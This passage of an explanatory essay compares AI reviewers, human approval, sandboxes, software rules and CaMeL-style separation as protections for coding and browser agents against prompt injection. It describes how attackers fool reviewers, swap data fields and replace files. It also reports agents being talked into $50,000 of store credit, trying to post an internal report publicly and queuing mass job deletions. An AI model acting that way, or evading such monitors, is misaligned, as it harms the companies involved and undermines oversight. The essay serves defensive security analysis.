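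The best answer to this objection is to give the supervisor no power except to refuse. If it can't start a payment, release a blocked one or change a limit, an attacker who fools it gets only what the agent would have done without a supervisor. Wang and colleagues apply this principle in ClawSentry, where the AI reviewers can read files but not change anything, and separate software makes the final decision. On one set of attacks hidden in add-ons for agents, ClawSentry cut the attacks' success rate against OpenAI's Codex from 39.6% to 2.6%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar division for legal decisions, in which an AI layer could deny a request, narrow it or demand further approval, but only the responsible person could approve it.

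Whether a supervisor can only restrict an agent or can also grant it access depends on what the agent could do without it. If the agent would otherwise have full access, auto mode's reviewer can only block actions. But if the user would otherwise have checked each command, the reviewer is approving commands on the user's behalf, and an attacker who fools it can get a command approved that the user might have rejected. Auto-review in Codex can let an agent act outside its sandbox, so an attacker who fools it may gain access that the sandbox alone would have denied.

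Even a supervisor that can only refuse payments has risks. An attacker who can't get a fraudulent payment approved might still plant text that makes the supervisor reject honest ones, which would stop the company from paying its bills. The company may also relax other protections because it trusts the supervisor, for example by raising the agent's spending limit. An attacker who fools the supervisor could then steal more than the old limit allowed. To be sure that such a supervisor doesn't make fraud easier, the company has to keep its earlier limits.

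## How does an AI supervisor compare with a human reviewer or fixed limits?

Before companies had AI reviewers, they controlled agents by having a person approve each risky action, or by setting fixed limits in ordinary software that made some actions impossible. An AI reviewer appears to be far better than a person who has to approve commands all day. It is a poor substitute for a fixed limit, which still holds when an attacker has fooled every model in the system, but a fixed limit can't judge whether an action makes sense.

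### People and auto mode on the same commands

In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers approved or refused an agent's permission requests in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

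Of the 1,053 commands, the testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 (143 − 6) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
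| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could veto a command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

The testers added so little partly because they did worse on the commands that auto mode missed. They caught only 5.2% of those (6 of 116), compared with 14.6% of the commands that auto mode caught (137 of 937). If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The errors were correlated, presumably because some commands looked less dangerous to both the testers and the model. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the overlap.

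Letting the person override auto mode's blocks would be much worse than letting either of them block a command. If the testers could have released anything auto mode blocked, and had judged it as they did in the study, the pair would have stopped only the 137 commands that both rejected (13.0%). Claude Code hands decisions back to the user when auto mode keeps refusing, and users can tell the agent to retry a refused action. A user who knows about the refusal would probably check the command more carefully than a tester who had no warning, but the study didn't measure this.

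### How far the result applies

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. Someone whose customer database was at risk might have read each command more carefully. Anthropic was also studying its own product. It recorded the testers' decisions, but a repeat by independent researchers would be more convincing.

A more serious limit for the question of manipulation is that nobody tried to persuade either reviewer. The researchers planted a dangerous command in an ordinary session, so the command probably had little to do with the task. Auto mode checks whether the user asked for an action, which makes this an easy case for it. A fooled invoice agent would request a payment that the user did ask for, but with the wrong account number. A person who knew the printing firm might notice the change when auto mode didn't.

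The published results also leave out how many harmless commands each side blocked. Auto mode is unlikely to have scored well by refusing nearly everything, since its false-alarm rate on real tool calls was 0.4% at launch. However, that figure comes from an earlier version and different commands.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same throughout. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' low block rate, because they let most dangerous commands through even when they were fresh.

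Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it asks them to approve. Careful users would also approve most permission requests, because most are harmless. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users read plans, though they may reject some for reasons unrelated to safety. It also suggests that a company would get more from human reviewers by asking them about a few large decisions. At Andon Labs, for instance, the attempt to buy MacBooks for $5 failed because a person had to complete the purchase.

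Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. A model scored sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data. A harm score of 7 out of 10 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live company database. Harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

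Users chose their own mode, so this comparison was not controlled. People who chose auto mode may have had different projects, more experience or better backups than people who kept approving commands themselves. They may also have given the agent longer tasks, which have more chances to go wrong.

The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety system flagged. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which contained serious harm. If the system flagged those 10 and 149 others among the manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3%. If it flagged the 10 and 407 others among the auto mode sessions, the rate would be 2.4%, although serious harm was equally common in both modes. Flagging could just as easily have made auto mode's advantage look smaller than it was. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions were flagged or what share of all sessions they were, so the data are consistent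 with the tester study but add only modest support.

### What fixed limits stop

A fixed limit applies whether or not anyone notices an attack. The table shows what protection remains if an attacker has fooled the agent and every AI supervisor.

| Limit | What it still stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Changes to files outside a chosen folder, and connections to sites that aren't approved | Damage inside the folder, and leaks through approved sites |
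| Software deny rule | Use of a banned tool, or commands that match a banned pattern | The same action in a form that the pattern doesn't match |
| Chrome's fixed checks | Agent-written web addresses that aren't known and public, and visits to listed sensitive sites without the user's consent | Harm on sites that the agent may already use |
| Spending cap | Losses above the cap | Fraud below it |

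A sandbox restricts more than the command a reviewer reads. Anthropic builds Claude Code's sandbox from operating system features, so its limits also apply to every script or program that a command starts. If a harmless-looking command launches a malicious program, the program still can't reach files or sites outside those limits. However, the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, and Anthropic says this isn't enough for an agent that runs completely unattended. A company can restrict much of what the built-in sandbox doesn't by running the whole agent inside a separate container or virtual machine.

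Some strict-sounding rules depend on a model's judgement, so they aren't fixed limits. Auto mode's "hard denies" are the few rules that apply whatever the user asks, but Anthropic writes them in ordinary English, and the reviewer that applies them is a model. An attacker might be able to keep it from recognising that an action breaks one of these rules.

Software enforces a different setting, `permissions.deny`, which Claude Code checks before consulting the reviewer. If a company puts the rule in its centrally managed settings, neither the user nor the reviewer can override it. The rule blocks a forbidden action even if the agent believes it has permission.

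These software rules can have gaps. A rule that blocks a particular command matches the command's text, so it may miss other ways to start the same program. Anthropic warns that such a rule isn't a security boundary around the program, and recommends the sandbox for limits that have to hold. Banning a whole tool is more reliable, because Claude Code then removes it from the agent's available tools. Users can also write rules that allow commands without review. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, but a narrow one can still let a destructive variation of an approved command run without review.

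Chrome combines a model's judgement with limits that the browser enforces. Parker explains that, for each task, the design gives the agent one set of origins (roughly, websites) it may read and another where it may also click and type. An agent comparing recipes shouldn't be able to read the user's email in another tab, even if a recipe page contains instructions to do so. The browser can enforce part of this separation by never sending the agent content from outside the readable set. Google first released a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

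When the agent tries to visit a new site, a variant of the User Alignment Critic decides whether the site belongs in each set. If an attacker manipulated that model, the browser would enforce the wrong boundary. The checks in the table would still apply, since ordinary software compares addresses with fixed lists. Restricting the addresses the agent writes matters because an attacker could use a specially made address to send out private data.

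A spending cap requires no judgement about whether a payment is honest. If the payment software limits the invoice agent to $2,000 a day and somebody checks the bank statement every five working days, a fraudster can steal at most $10,000 before the check:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until somebody notices

The cap has to be high enough for the company's real bills, so it will usually leave room for some fraud. It also has to be set in the payment software rather than in an agent's instructions. Seymour Cash was instructed to keep a 50% margin on every price, but Claudius could talk it into exceptions. A software cap on store credit would have prevented one of Andon's other agents from giving a customer $50,000 in credit, whatever the customer told it.

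### Separating the plan from the data

A company can also use software to prevent outside text from determining the agent's actions. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed the dual-LLM pattern for this purpose in 2023. Its privileged model can use tools but never receives outside text, which goes to a quarantined model with no tools. The privileged model can output an instruction such as "show the user summary 1" without receiving the summary's text.

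Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this design. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who has altered the notes can't add a new action, but may be able to make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The privileged model would then send the document to the attacker while following a plan that looks correct.

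DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) adds a check on where data comes from. For a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts an address and sends a reminder to it.
2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When it needs to find the address, it gives the email to the quarantined model.
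3. The interpreter tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so it gets a tag that marks it as untrusted.
4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policy. If the policy allows messages only to trusted addresses and this one is unknown, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the user.

No model takes part in the last step, so an attacker can't talk the interpreter out of the policy.

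*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines 144 combinations of a banking task and an attack from AgentDojo. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would normally never include, so separating planning from data was usually enough to stop it. In the other 47, the plan already contained the actions the attacker wanted, such as a payment, so stopping the attack generally requires rules about the data.

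### What the separation costs

The main drawback of CaMeL is that the agent completes fewer tasks, because it has to plan before it has read anything. If an ordinary agent opens an email and finds that it needs another document, it can fetch that document. CaMeL can do so only if the plan already allowed for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures on ordinary tasks had this cause. The planning model must also be given the format of each tool's results in advance, so somebody has to document it.

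Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an unprotected agent's. In *SecureClaw* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. The rival system in that test, which lets an agent react to each result, completed 59 but didn't stop every attack. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on banking tasks with its data policies turned on. It blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but completed only 18 of 48 task runs, about half as many as with the policies off.

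Data policies explain part of the variation. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured an average loss of 21.6 percentage points for agents with no data policies, so a company that needs such policies should expect to lose more.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect this way, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote branches for everything it thought might appear. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. This approach kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker still couldn't add a new branch, but could sometimes make the agent take the wrong one, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice that the plan said to close.

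Even perfect enforcement can't stop an attack when the task is to follow outside text. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori on software whose security properties they verified with a computer-checked proof. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policies, because its planning model could mark chosen pieces of outside data as acceptable before reading them. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it described, much as an invoice agent does every day, and the attacker had replaced the file.

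Somebody also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, a burden DeepMind's researchers acknowledge. If the policies are too strict, the interpreter will keep prompting the user for permission, and the user may start approving everything. The software that enforces the policies can also have faults. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's tracking can miss a secret that leaks through a step the program skipped. Programmers can fix such a fault once they find it, but until then an attack that exploits it may succeed every time.

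### The dispute over probabilistic guards

Willison objects to AI reviewers mainly because they reduce the chance of a successful attack but don't eliminate it. When auto mode came out, he wrote in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) that he was unconvinced by protections against prompt injection that rely on AI, because they are "non-deterministic by nature". He wanted his agents in a sandbox that predictably restricts file access and network connections. A year earlier, he had argued that in application security "99% is a failing grade", since an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

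That 1% matters when attackers can keep trying, since about 300 independent attempts would give them a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If a sandbox blocks a site, all 300 attempts to connect to it will fail, unless the sandbox has a fault.

By August, Willison's view of auto mode had softened somewhat. After reading about the tester study, he agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

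Developers reply that people turn off limits that get in their way. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's default restrictions on Codex block even ordinary network requests until the user approves them. Some users then give the agent full access, which removes the sandbox. Others write rules so broad that they remove most of the sandbox's protection. A sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed any command beginning with "python", which can run almost anything. One user had set Codex to always allow a command that launched another copy of Codex without restrictions.

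Anthropic found the same behaviour on a larger scale. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. Even Willison, who is deeply concerned about the risks, writes in *Living dangerously with Claude* that he gets "enormous value" from agents with as few restrictions as possible.

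A rough calculation shows when the developers' argument works. Suppose a fixed limit stops every dangerous action while it is on, but users turn it off for 25% of their work. If dangerous actions are spread evenly across all their work, 25% get through. A reviewer that misses 11% would let fewer through, provided that everyone leaves it on. Under these assumptions, the reviewer is safer whenever its miss rate is lower than the share of work for which users would turn off the limit.

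Both of these example figures favour the reviewer. The 25% comes from people avoiding constant permission requests, and fewer people might turn off a sandbox that rarely interrupted them. The 11% comes from planted commands, and an attacker who studied the reviewer could probably raise it. A company can also reduce the 25% to nearly zero by giving its staff no choice. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes settings that keep Codex in its sandbox and that users cannot override. The developers' argument is therefore much stronger for individuals who manage their own computers than for companies that control settings centrally.

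The developers don't claim that their AI reviewers are secure boundaries. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems like Auto-review to ever provide "deterministic guarantees". Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. This advice doesn't necessarily conflict with the tester study, because reading one important change carefully is a different task from answering the fifty-first request of the day.

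### Using a reviewer inside fixed limits

A fixed limit can reduce the number of decisions that depend on a model. In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 agent actions, the sandbox left only 720 for Auto-review to judge, and Auto-review left only three for the user.

With the sandbox alone, a person would have had to answer all 720 requests instead of three. If people pay more attention when they get fewer requests, as the tester study suggests, those three decisions should also be better. Without the sandbox, all 10,000 actions would have needed a reviewer's judgement or gone ahead unchecked.

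The snapshot doesn't measure security, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the approved actions were harmful. Actions inside the sandbox weren't necessarily safe either, since an agent can destroy valuable files in the folder where it is allowed to work. OpenAI also says the ratios depend on the work and the settings.

Two incidents at Anthropic show why a company might want both an AI supervisor and fixed limits. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped it, but a fixed list of blocked sites could have done so without judgement. OpenAI blocks a public text-sharing site this way on its network. In the other, an agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand containers and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the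 commands before they ran. A rule banning them would also have blocked legitimate work, because engineers sometimes need to stop processes and delete jobs.
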